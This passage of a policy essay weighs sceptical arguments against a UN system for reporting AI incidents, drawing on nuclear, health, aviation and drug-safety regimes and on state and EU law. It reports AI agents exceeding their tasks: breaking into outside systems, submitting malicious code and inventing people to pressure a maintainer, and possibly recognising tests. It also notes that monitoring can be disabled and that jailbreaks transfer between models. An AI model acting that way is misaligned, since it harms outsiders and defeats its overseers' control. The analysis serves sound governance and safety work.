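Developers can lose more of this time than the UN would. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company did not find one of its four test incidents, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had left out the set that contained the incident. After a seven-month delay, a model with a 12-month service life has about 42% of that life left, and no government has yet heard about the incident.

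### Whether the lessons expire with the model

The calculation assumes that a report applies to only one model. If a later model can fail in the same way, the report keeps some of its value after the first model is retired. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can be used to check that assumption.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer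 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would do the same. In each one, the model had a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate for Anthropic's later models was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Going by these figures alone, a report on Mythos 5 would have been out of date within months.

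In OpenAI's models, the rate rose instead, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three. A reader who had set aside the July report because it seemed to concern only one Anthropic model would have missed the same behaviour in a newer model from another company.

Neither trend is certain. The later Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether the later models had improved or had just recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. The researchers still counted its attacks as breaches of its instructions because the targets were outside the task.

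Failures at other organisations are better evidence that the lessons last. Besides the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet although its instructions said it was offline. Anyone who runs such exercises can check for that mistake, whichever model they are testing. AISI also drew lessons that do not depend on the model, which were to restrict internet access, monitor agents while they work, and assume a capable model may go beyond its task.

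Some lessons also become more accurate with time. AISI noted in its first report that it had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, so clearer instructions seemed an obvious remedy. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a similar remedy by replaying the original attack with information added to Mythos 5's summary of its own earlier work. With 16 clarifications about the maintainer and the setting, the model continued the attack in every run. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. They published these results on 23 October, more than 11 weeks after AISI's first report, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) dates to 4 August. The early report gave other testers something to act on within a week, but the later one corrected the impression that better instructions would be enough.

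Fast reporting does not guarantee that anyone will act, either. The agents in UK AISI's test began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had announced that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. AISI employs specialists in this kind of risk, and the news was public, so it did not need to wait for a UN notice. The two set-ups differed, since only AISI had deliberately granted internet access, but AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models became more capable.

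### Passing on a single report

Some international systems already have rules for passing on urgent reports. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country where it happens must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through it, the countries that may be affected. It must say what happened, when and where, and then send further details as they become available, such as the likely cause, the weather and the measures taken to protect people. The IAEA must in turn inform its members and the other parties without delay, and neither step requires a meeting or an agreed text. The agency and each party keep a contact point, and those for urgent notices must be available around the clock.

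The International Health Regulations set actual deadlines:

1. National authorities assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours.
2. If an event meets two of the four criteria, the country notifies the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
3. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports, for example from doctors or newspapers. It asks the country concerned for verification, and the country owes it a first reply within 24 hours.
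4. If the country refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

The third and fourth steps matter most for AI, because they allow the international body to begin without a government's report. If a UN body had had the same powers in July 2026, it could have read Hugging Face's public notice on the 16th and asked the United States for information that day. The United States would have had little to report, since OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. But the US government had the authority to ask American developers to check their systems, and it would have received the request three days before OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert.

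The international system for reporting health emergencies has worked within days. On 15 April 2009, a US laboratory identified a new strain of influenza in a Californian patient, and two days later it found a second case. The United States notified the WHO on 18 April, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April.

The WHO's process also failed badly in the West African Ebola epidemic, which probably began in Guinea in December 2013. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified disease on 13 March 2014, and the WHO announced an Ebola outbreak on 23 March. It did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, when countries had reported more than 900 deaths. The report itself moved fairly quickly. Most of the delay came before it, while local clinics failed to recognise the disease, and after it, while the WHO hesitated to declare an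 emergency.

Nuclear reporting has also had delays. During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan informed the IAEA, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed information. The requirement to report "forthwith" works much better for the first notice than for later updates. A country has few engineers to spare for writing updates during an emergency, and an AI developer would have the same problem.

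These cases weaken the claim that an intergovernmental system cannot pass on a report in time. They also show that a fast notice can be wasted if the recipient waits for certainty before acting. A reporting system for AI incidents could reduce that risk by sending every notice directly to national cyber agencies, without first asking a committee to decide how serious it is.

### How much delay each use can bear

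Delay in creating a UN reporting system harms accountability less than it harms the other purposes of reporting, but it still does some damage. If no rule requires developers to preserve their logs from the first day, the evidence may be gone by the time an investigator asks for it. National governments can require developers to keep logs without waiting for the UN.

Most of the argument also does not apply to trend assessment. Its purpose is to compare one year with another, so a count published in 2027 can include a model that was retired in 2026. Slow revision is even an advantage, because years cannot be compared if the definition changes every year. The main drawback is a late start. A system that opened in 2029 would have no official figures for 2026, although the Panel could begin earlier with public records. The United Nations report already refers to incident databases at the OECD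 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Delay harms shared learning more, but the harm depends on the finding. After two months, a finding about how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders may no longer describe the newest model, while a finding about misconfigured internet access remains useful. A UN body that published within a few months would release some findings of the first kind too late, but few of the second. A yearly report would be too slow for engineers unless the body also published thematic briefs during the year.

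That leaves early warning, which none of the UN's existing AI bodies could provide. A new body with round-the-clock contact points could do much better, but under deadlines like those in the health regulations, a government would still have three days: 48 hours to assess an event and 24 to report it. Even if OpenAI had noticed the July break-in at once, a notice sent at the end of those three days would have come too late for Hugging Face, which had already stopped the agents. The notice could still have helped others, because the agents remained active for several more days. A direct call from the developer would always reach the company under attack faster than a message that first had to pass through a government and a UN office.

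## The argument that private firms hold the information

Even a UN office that could forward a notice within minutes would need someone to send it one. According to the second sceptical argument, no government would know enough to do so:

1. The UN deals with states, so a duty to report would fall on states.
2. A state can report only what it knows.
3. Agents' logs, training records and safety-test results sit with a few companies.
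4. A UN body would therefore receive little that it could not have read in the press.

The first three steps are broadly right. But the conclusion also requires that states cannot or will not make the companies share the information, and most of the dispute is about that.

Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) made an early version of the argument in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University. They observed that a few private companies, mostly in the United States, held most of the safety expertise and computing power. They thought this limited international regulation, especially by the UN, and advised the UN to build norms and consensus instead of acting as a technical regulator. They still wanted companies to submit their safety plans to international scrutiny, and wanted settings in which developers could teach regulators.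 They also warned that new capabilities can go unnoticed during development, in which case the company does not know about them either.

The concentration has barely fallen since 2023, although China now plays a larger role. The Next Web, summarising the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, put the US share of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers at about three-quarters and China's at roughly 15%. Developers still run many of the safety assessments of their own models.

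Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's mandate required companies to report illegal content, which would not cover an agent that escapes from a test. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

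### Where a report can get lost

If an agent escapes from a test in California, the UN can learn of it through official channels only after the developer notices, decides that the event is reportable and tells a US authority, and that authority tells the UN body.

A developer may not notice an incident right away, and some of the evidence may be gone by the time it does. In July 2026, OpenAI did not notice one for more than eight days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission believes that early signs of an incident are often scattered and short-lived, and that companies easily overwrite them before they know anything is wrong. The Commission therefore wants developers to keep relevant records continuously.

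A developer that has noticed an incident will probably consult its lawyers, who have to judge whether the event meets the legal definition and how a report might hurt the developer in court. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal leaves open whether this will hold in practice.

Commercial secrecy can then limit what others learn from the report. In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the governor and legislators may see them, but possibly without anything the companies call trade secrets. Finally, the authority may choose not to send the report abroad, because nothing obliges it to.

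These losses multiply. Let *d* be the share of incidents that developers detect, *r* the share of those that they report, and *f* the share of reports that the national authority forwards. The UN body's coverage is then *d* × *r* × *f*. Nobody knows the real shares, but if each were 80%, the body would hear of 51% of incidents. Forwarding every report would raise this to 64%, and forwarding only a tenth would cut it to about 6%. A UN rule on forwarding therefore could not make up for incidents that developers miss or keep quiet about.

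### What the law now compels

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after a loss of control or theft of a model; a catastrophe; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | No duty. The law lists state bodies and the federal government as possible recipients, and no foreign ones |
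| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same events | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | No duty. The office may inform "other governmental entities", a phrase that neither names nor excludes foreign ones |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office | No duty. The Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it |
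| White House Accord | Problems that a company's own controls, staff or auditors find | None | A committee of the company's board | Not addressed; no government receives the reports |
| US federal process announced in October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design in early November | Unknown |

California's threshold is high. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

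- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law reserves the term for risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
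- A model deceives its developer to get around controls. This counts only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

As far as has been reported, the July break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, which is probably why California officials put it below the state law's threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called that gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had also asked the state to strengthen the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also raises doubts about what consequences will follow once a company has reported.

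From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. A UN body that tracked trends could use this summary if it were public, but the best-known AI break-in of 2026 would probably not appear in it.

New York copied California's definition almost word for word, so its law would probably not have covered the July break-in either. Its reporting deadline is stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report by prolonging its investigation. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

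Both states would let a developer satisfy their rules by reporting under an equivalent federal rule, if the federal government adopted one and the state's office approved it. New York would still require a copy of the report.

The European duty covers more. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. The Code of Practice describes this duty in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show another way that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

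Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The July break-in seems to fit the five-day category. The reports must also contain enough for others to learn from. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents: the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must then send an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

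OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the July break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. At least in Europe, then, the claim that governments know only what they read in the press is out of date. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's first public statement, so later cases will better show how companies behave when the Commission can punish them.

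Deadlines that start on discovery cannot shorten the time before discovery. OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. If all three deadlines had been counted from 20 July, New York's would have fallen on 23 July, the EU's on 25 July and California's on 4 August.

### The White House Accord and the federal process

The main federal instrument is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports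 from the other three.

The accord followed several disclosures that models had broken into other organisations' systems. Its internal controls are meant to prevent such intrusions, but Mascellino describes no duty to report them to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These outside auditors will have some knowledge of what goes wrong inside the companies, but under the accord they report to the board.

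A reporting channel to Washington began to form in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during a test. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

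The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the process. Around the same time, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. It is unclear how the task force would enforce immediate disclosure, since the accord created no regulatory requirements. Still, the visa case shows that a developer will sometimes voluntarily disclose an embarrassing incident far below California's threshold.

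### Who may tell the UN

None of these rules requires anyone to share information with a UN body, and they differ in how much sharing they would allow. California's list of possible recipients includes no one beyond the federal government, which would have to decide whether to send a report further. New York's looser wording lets its office consider the need to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". A lawyer could argue that a foreign government is a governmental entity, though the legislature may have had only American ones in mind.

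EU law comes closest to providing for international exchange. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states give confidential information to regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements with them. This clause would not obviously cover a UN body, which is not a national regulator. The article also preserves the authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings across borders. Under existing law, EU authorities might therefore be able to send the UN a short notice without trade secrets, but probably not a full report.

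This European route weakens the sceptical argument because it does not depend on the government of the developer's home country. A Californian company that sells its models in Europe has to answer to the AI Office, and 27 UN members belong to the EU.

### How an air accident reaches the UN

Airlines, nuclear operators and drug makers also hold the facts about their own failures, and their reports still reach international bodies. The route those reports take is easiest to trace in aviation.

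Suppose an Airbus belonging to a US airline runs off a runway in Ohio and several passengers break their legs. Federal regulations require the airline to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent government agency. The airline must also preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records until the board takes custody of them, after which the investigation no longer depends on what the airline chooses to disclose.

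The international duty comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation. The investigating country must notify the other countries with a stake in the aircraft, including the one responsible for its design. It must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, unless the aircraft is very light. It must send the notice without waiting for missing details. In the Ohio case, France could appoint a representative to take part in the investigation, with Airbus engineers as advisers.

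Annex 13 requires a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should be public within a year if possible, and ICAO receives a copy if the aircraft is large. An investigation's sole objective is prevention, and it does not assign blame, so the system serves shared learning and leaves accountability to the courts.

ICAO relies on governments for information, and governments rely on investigators with legal powers over evidence, so ICAO never has to ask the airline. The least reliable step is publishing the final report. Many countries do this late or never, and the airlines' trade association regularly complains about it.

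Reports about medicines take a simpler route. A drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect has 15 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration. Doctors and patients can also report to the agency through its MedWatch programme. More than 150 countries belong to a World Health Organization programme through which national regulators send such case reports to VigiBase, a global database run from Uppsala, Sweden. Nuclear operators also have regular reporting channels, separate from the emergency convention. Wei and Heim count three at the International Atomic Energy Agency, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

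The fact that private firms hold the information does not by itself keep it from the UN. The main thing AI lacks, compared with aviation, is an independent investigator between the companies and the UN. As GovAI points out, EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation, and the public learned of the 2026 incidents from AI firms, their victims, independent researchers and government testers. No agency can take custody of a developer's logs the way an air safety board takes custody of a flight recorder.

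### Few developers, in two countries

Sceptics can answer that frontier AI differs from aviation in ways that better laws would not change. The world has hundreds of airlines, and nearly every country has passengers at risk on foreign aircraft, so each government gains from the others' reports. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and either the United States or China could keep much of the information out of the record by declining to forward reports.

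The small number of firms also makes anonymity hard to protect. If a regulator removes an airline's name from a report about a faulty valve, hundreds of airlines could still be the source. A report about agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test could have come from perhaps five or six firms, and a journalist could quickly narrow those down.

A more serious difference is that much of what matters happens inside the companies. An aircraft crashes on somebody's land, in front of witnesses, but when an agent takes over a server in its developer's own network, only the developer can read the traces it leaves. This happened with OpenAI's agents before they reached Hugging Face. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, though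 the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

It is also less clear how far the EU's duty applies to a model that a company never puts on the market, and one of the two models in the July break-in was a research prototype.

Some of these differences weaken the sceptics' case. A regulator with six companies to supervise could place an inspector in each, which no aviation authority could do for every aircraft. And once an agent reaches systems outside the company, the developer no longer holds all the facts. Hugging Face had logs of the July break-in before OpenAI knew about it. Wei and Heim make a similar point about AI in general use, where companies further along the supply chain, users and victims may each know some of the facts. The sceptics' premise is therefore much stronger for failures that stay inside a company than for those that reach other people's systems.

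### Getting more incidents reported

Wei and Heim drew lessons from nine US industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines, pesticides and dams. One lesson is to separate learning from accountability, since the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports. Wei and Heim suggest a voluntary channel for sharing lessons and another through which citizens can report harms and prompt an audit.

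New York's penalties do not quite create this problem, because they punish companies for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. But they apply only above the high threshold. Below it, a company has no duty to report and may reasonably wonder what an official would do about an incident it disclosed voluntarily.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of people. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. One study they cite estimated that the regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that also came from other sources. Staff in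 a hospital emergency department identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and risk managers found some that the staff had not reported.

In the earlier arithmetic, with *d* and *r* both at 80%, a national authority hears of 64% of incidents from developers. If victims independently reported half of all incidents, it would hear of 1 − (0.36 × 0.5), or 82%. The real gain would be smaller, because victims are also likely to miss the quiet intrusions that developers miss. Some of these channels already exist. California's law provides for reports from the public, as New York's will from January 2027, and signatories of the EU's code must give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Signatories must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and public databases, where several of the 2026 cases first became known.

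Official backing seems to help as well. Independent AI incident databases depend on volunteers and press coverage, and most of the top contributors to the best-known one come from civil society. Wei and Heim contrast that database with a US database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional bodies. Eight of the nine industries they examined had gone beyond independent databases.

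This evidence supports the recommendations but does not prove them. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries where reporting was already robust, so their study cannot show how often the same designs fail elsewhere. The 91% figure also comes from an easy case, because a bird strike is a discrete event that often leaves a dent, and airlines don't lose customers by reporting one.

Most of these choices belong to national lawmakers, but a UN process could help set the common standard that separate systems need to pool their reports. Wei and Heim mention proposals for a "federated" system in which governments, companies and non-profit groups would all adopt such a standard, and Costa Rica's representative proposed something similar in Geneva. A common format would make reports easier to forward, but each country would still have to pass a law requiring its own authority to send them.

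## The argument that incident details are too dangerous to circulate

According to the third sceptical argument, every incident report sent to the UN would be either dangerous or useless. Suppose a US agency has a full report on an escaped AI agent and is willing to share it. If the report explains how the agent got out and which weakness it used, engineers elsewhere can fix the same fault, but attackers can copy the method. If the agency removes those details, the report no longer helps either group.

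The argument concerns dual-use details, which help defenders fix a weakness but also help attackers exploit it. UN bodies have long recognised the problem. The IAEA's guidance *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* warns that people planning a malicious act may benefit from sensitive information. Its definition of sensitive information also covers information that would compromise security if the people who need it could not use it, so secrecy can do harm too.

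The dilemma rests on two assumptions, each of which is true in some cases. One is that the same details are useful to defenders and attackers. The other is that every recipient must get the same version of a report at the same time.

### Rivals among the recipients

A developer that finds a serious flaw can share the details with only a few people it trusts. A report sent to all 193 UN members would reach some states that run hacking operations against other members. North Korea would receive it, for example. A panel of experts working for the Security Council investigated 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, which it valued at about $3 billion.

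The more parties hold a document, the more likely it is to leak. If each holder has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with five holders, 18% with 20, and 86% with 193, the number of UN member states. The 1% is invented and real leaks are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

A government can also do harm with a weakness it keeps secret. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Microsoft warned in 2022 that this could help the state stockpile flaws for later use. The US National Security Agency kept a method of breaking into Windows computers secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017.

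Microsoft has faced the same problem in a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member for leaking. In August 2025 it stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries, such as China, where companies must report flaws to the government. Those members remain in the programme but now get only a written description when the fix comes out. A UN body could also give some members less detail, and later, although it would be awkward for an organisation of formally equal states to decide which ones.

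### Which details stay dangerous

| Kind of content | Who could misuse it | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software weaknesses | Criminals and hostile states | Until users install a fix, which takes weeks to years |
| Ways round a model's safeguards | Anyone the safeguards are supposed to stop | Until the developer closes the gap; indefinitely if anyone can download the model |
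| Biological or chemical content | Someone trying to make a weapon | Decades |
| Trade secrets | Competing developers | Probably a year or two, until the methods are out of date |
| Classified intelligence | The target of the spying | Years to decades, for as long as it could expose a source |

The danger from software weaknesses fades the most predictably, but it lasts until users install the fix. Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published the method for exploiting it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack still used that method to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, because their owners had not installed the fix.

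Gaps in a model's safeguards are less predictable. A developer can retrain a model it runs on its own servers, but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. A report on one model can also expose others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that attack texts developed on small open models also worked on commercial ones.

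The danger with this kind of content may be that an AI model reads it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring of its own agents has gaps and can be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic left the specifics out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a later model could pick them up. A confidential UN file would avoid this danger unless someone posted it online.

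The danger of biological details hardly fades with time, because the human body can't be patched like software. Sharing such details selectively has also proved difficult. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out the methods from papers on making bird flu spread between mammals, and to give the full text only to people with a legitimate need. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system in time for the two papers. The board then changed its advice, and both papers appeared that spring and summer. A UN body that wanted to restrict who sees such details would need a system in place before the incident.

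Trade secrets are a separate concern because leaking them mostly hurts the company that owns them. Classified intelligence matters less than it might seem, because a government rarely has to expose a spy to report an accident at one of its own companies. It might have to when reporting an accident in a rival country.

### An imaginary notice

There is no agreed template for a UN incident notice, so the fields below are based on what each of the four functions of reporting requires. The incident is invented.

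| Field | Entry | Early warning | Shared learning | Trend assessment | Accountability | Dual-use detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time noticed and likely start | 2 March, 14:10 UTC; probably began 28 February | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current status | Agents still active | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| What happened | Agents left a test and entered outside systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
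| Severity | 3 on an agreed scale of 1 to 5 | Yes | – | Yes | – | No |
| Exposed product | A widely used file-transfer server | Yes | – | – | – | Partly |
| Signs to look for | Two network addresses and an unfamiliar account name | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Protective step | Disconnect the server and change its passwords | Yes | Yes | – | – | No |
| Contact | The UN body's duty officer | Yes | – | – | – | No |
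| Model type and setting | Unreleased model in a hacking test, usual safeguards off | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm found so far | Agents read one customer database; no injuries | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| General cause | Test machine had an internet connection by mistake | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer's name | Company A | – | – | – | Yes | No |
| Victim's name | Company B | – | – | – | Yes | No |
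| How the agents got past the safeguards | Step-by-step account by the developer's engineers | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| How the software weakness works | Technical analysis | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Full agent logs | Several thousand recorded actions | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

Early warning needs eight of the sixteen fields, and none of the three that clearly contain dual-use detail. A hospital that uses the file-transfer server can disconnect it without knowing how the agents broke in. Trend assessment needs six fields, none of which contain dual-use detail. Dual-use detail is therefore a weak objection to a UN body that only issues early warnings or assesses trends.

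The difficult field in an incident notice is the name of the exposed product. If it is included, attackers learn where to look for a flaw, and AI agents can now search for one much faster than people could. But without the name, a hospital that uses the product doesn't know what to disconnect. Once agents are using the flaw against outsiders, naming the product is probably worth the risk. If an AI developer found the flaw in a test and nobody has used it, the developer should tell the product's maker first.

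Readers also have to take a warning with few details on trust. A hospital manager who is told to shut down a server, but not why, will weigh an unexplained risk against the disruption a shutdown is certain to cause, and may wait. The UN body would need a record of accurate warnings before such notices had much effect.

Shared learning is harder because it needs nine fields, including all three with dual-use detail, but developers can still learn a good deal from the other six. In its account of the four incidents in which Claude models reached real outside systems, Anthropic gave the general cause and described its search for more cases. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other incidents as severe. Another developer could run the same search without knowing how Claude entered the outside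 systems. Anthropic also wrote that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs with its cyber safeguards disabled, a figure that is useful to other testers but would help an attacker little.

### What the redacted version leaves out

The best evidence that removing details can mislead readers comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Anthropic let METR read the internal version of its August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because they trusted the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence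 suggested.

This supports the sceptics, since someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. But Jurkovic and colleagues published their verdict without the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The verdict can help a government decide how far to trust the monitoring, but it is of little use to an engineer at another company who needs to check for the same gaps.

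The next redactions were much heavier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the company's public and private statements on the subject. The report Anthropic published in August described a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, the company put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

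METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. A reader who saw only "not yet" would have been unlikely to realize this.

According to METR, Anthropic wanted these redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a concern that has little to do with helping hackers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Speeding up rivals could itself be dangerous, but a company would want to keep such information secret even if it weren't. If a reporting body let developers alone decide what was too dangerous to share, they would probably withhold many trade secrets on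 those grounds.

Removing details does not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that the information the companies redacted was not important to its conclusions, except where noted. In March, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but publicly criticised some of Anthropic's reasoning and noted minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed.

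Under the terms of the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A UN notice could include the same kind of statement, so that readers would know when the missing information mattered. The statement would be credible only if someone outside the company had read the full version.

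Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries about relying on evaluators when outsiders see only their verdicts, because outsiders then cannot tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also observes that researchers at AI companies read one another's public reports for practical ideas on training and monitoring, but usually find too little detail to help much. Companies have tried sharing evidence privately, but found it very difficult.

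Cotra proposes publishing far more, and offers METR's study of the Hugging Face break-in as a partial example. The study withholds its prompts and code, but Cotra, who worked on it, thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. The second half of the dilemma is therefore too strong as a general rule, because readers can still learn from a report that leaves out quite a lot, depending on what it leaves out.

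### How well UN bodies keep secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an example of how a body can have near-universal membership without giving every member access to all its information. It has 193 member states and is independent of the UN but works closely with it. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so it handles both trade secrets and information about weapons.

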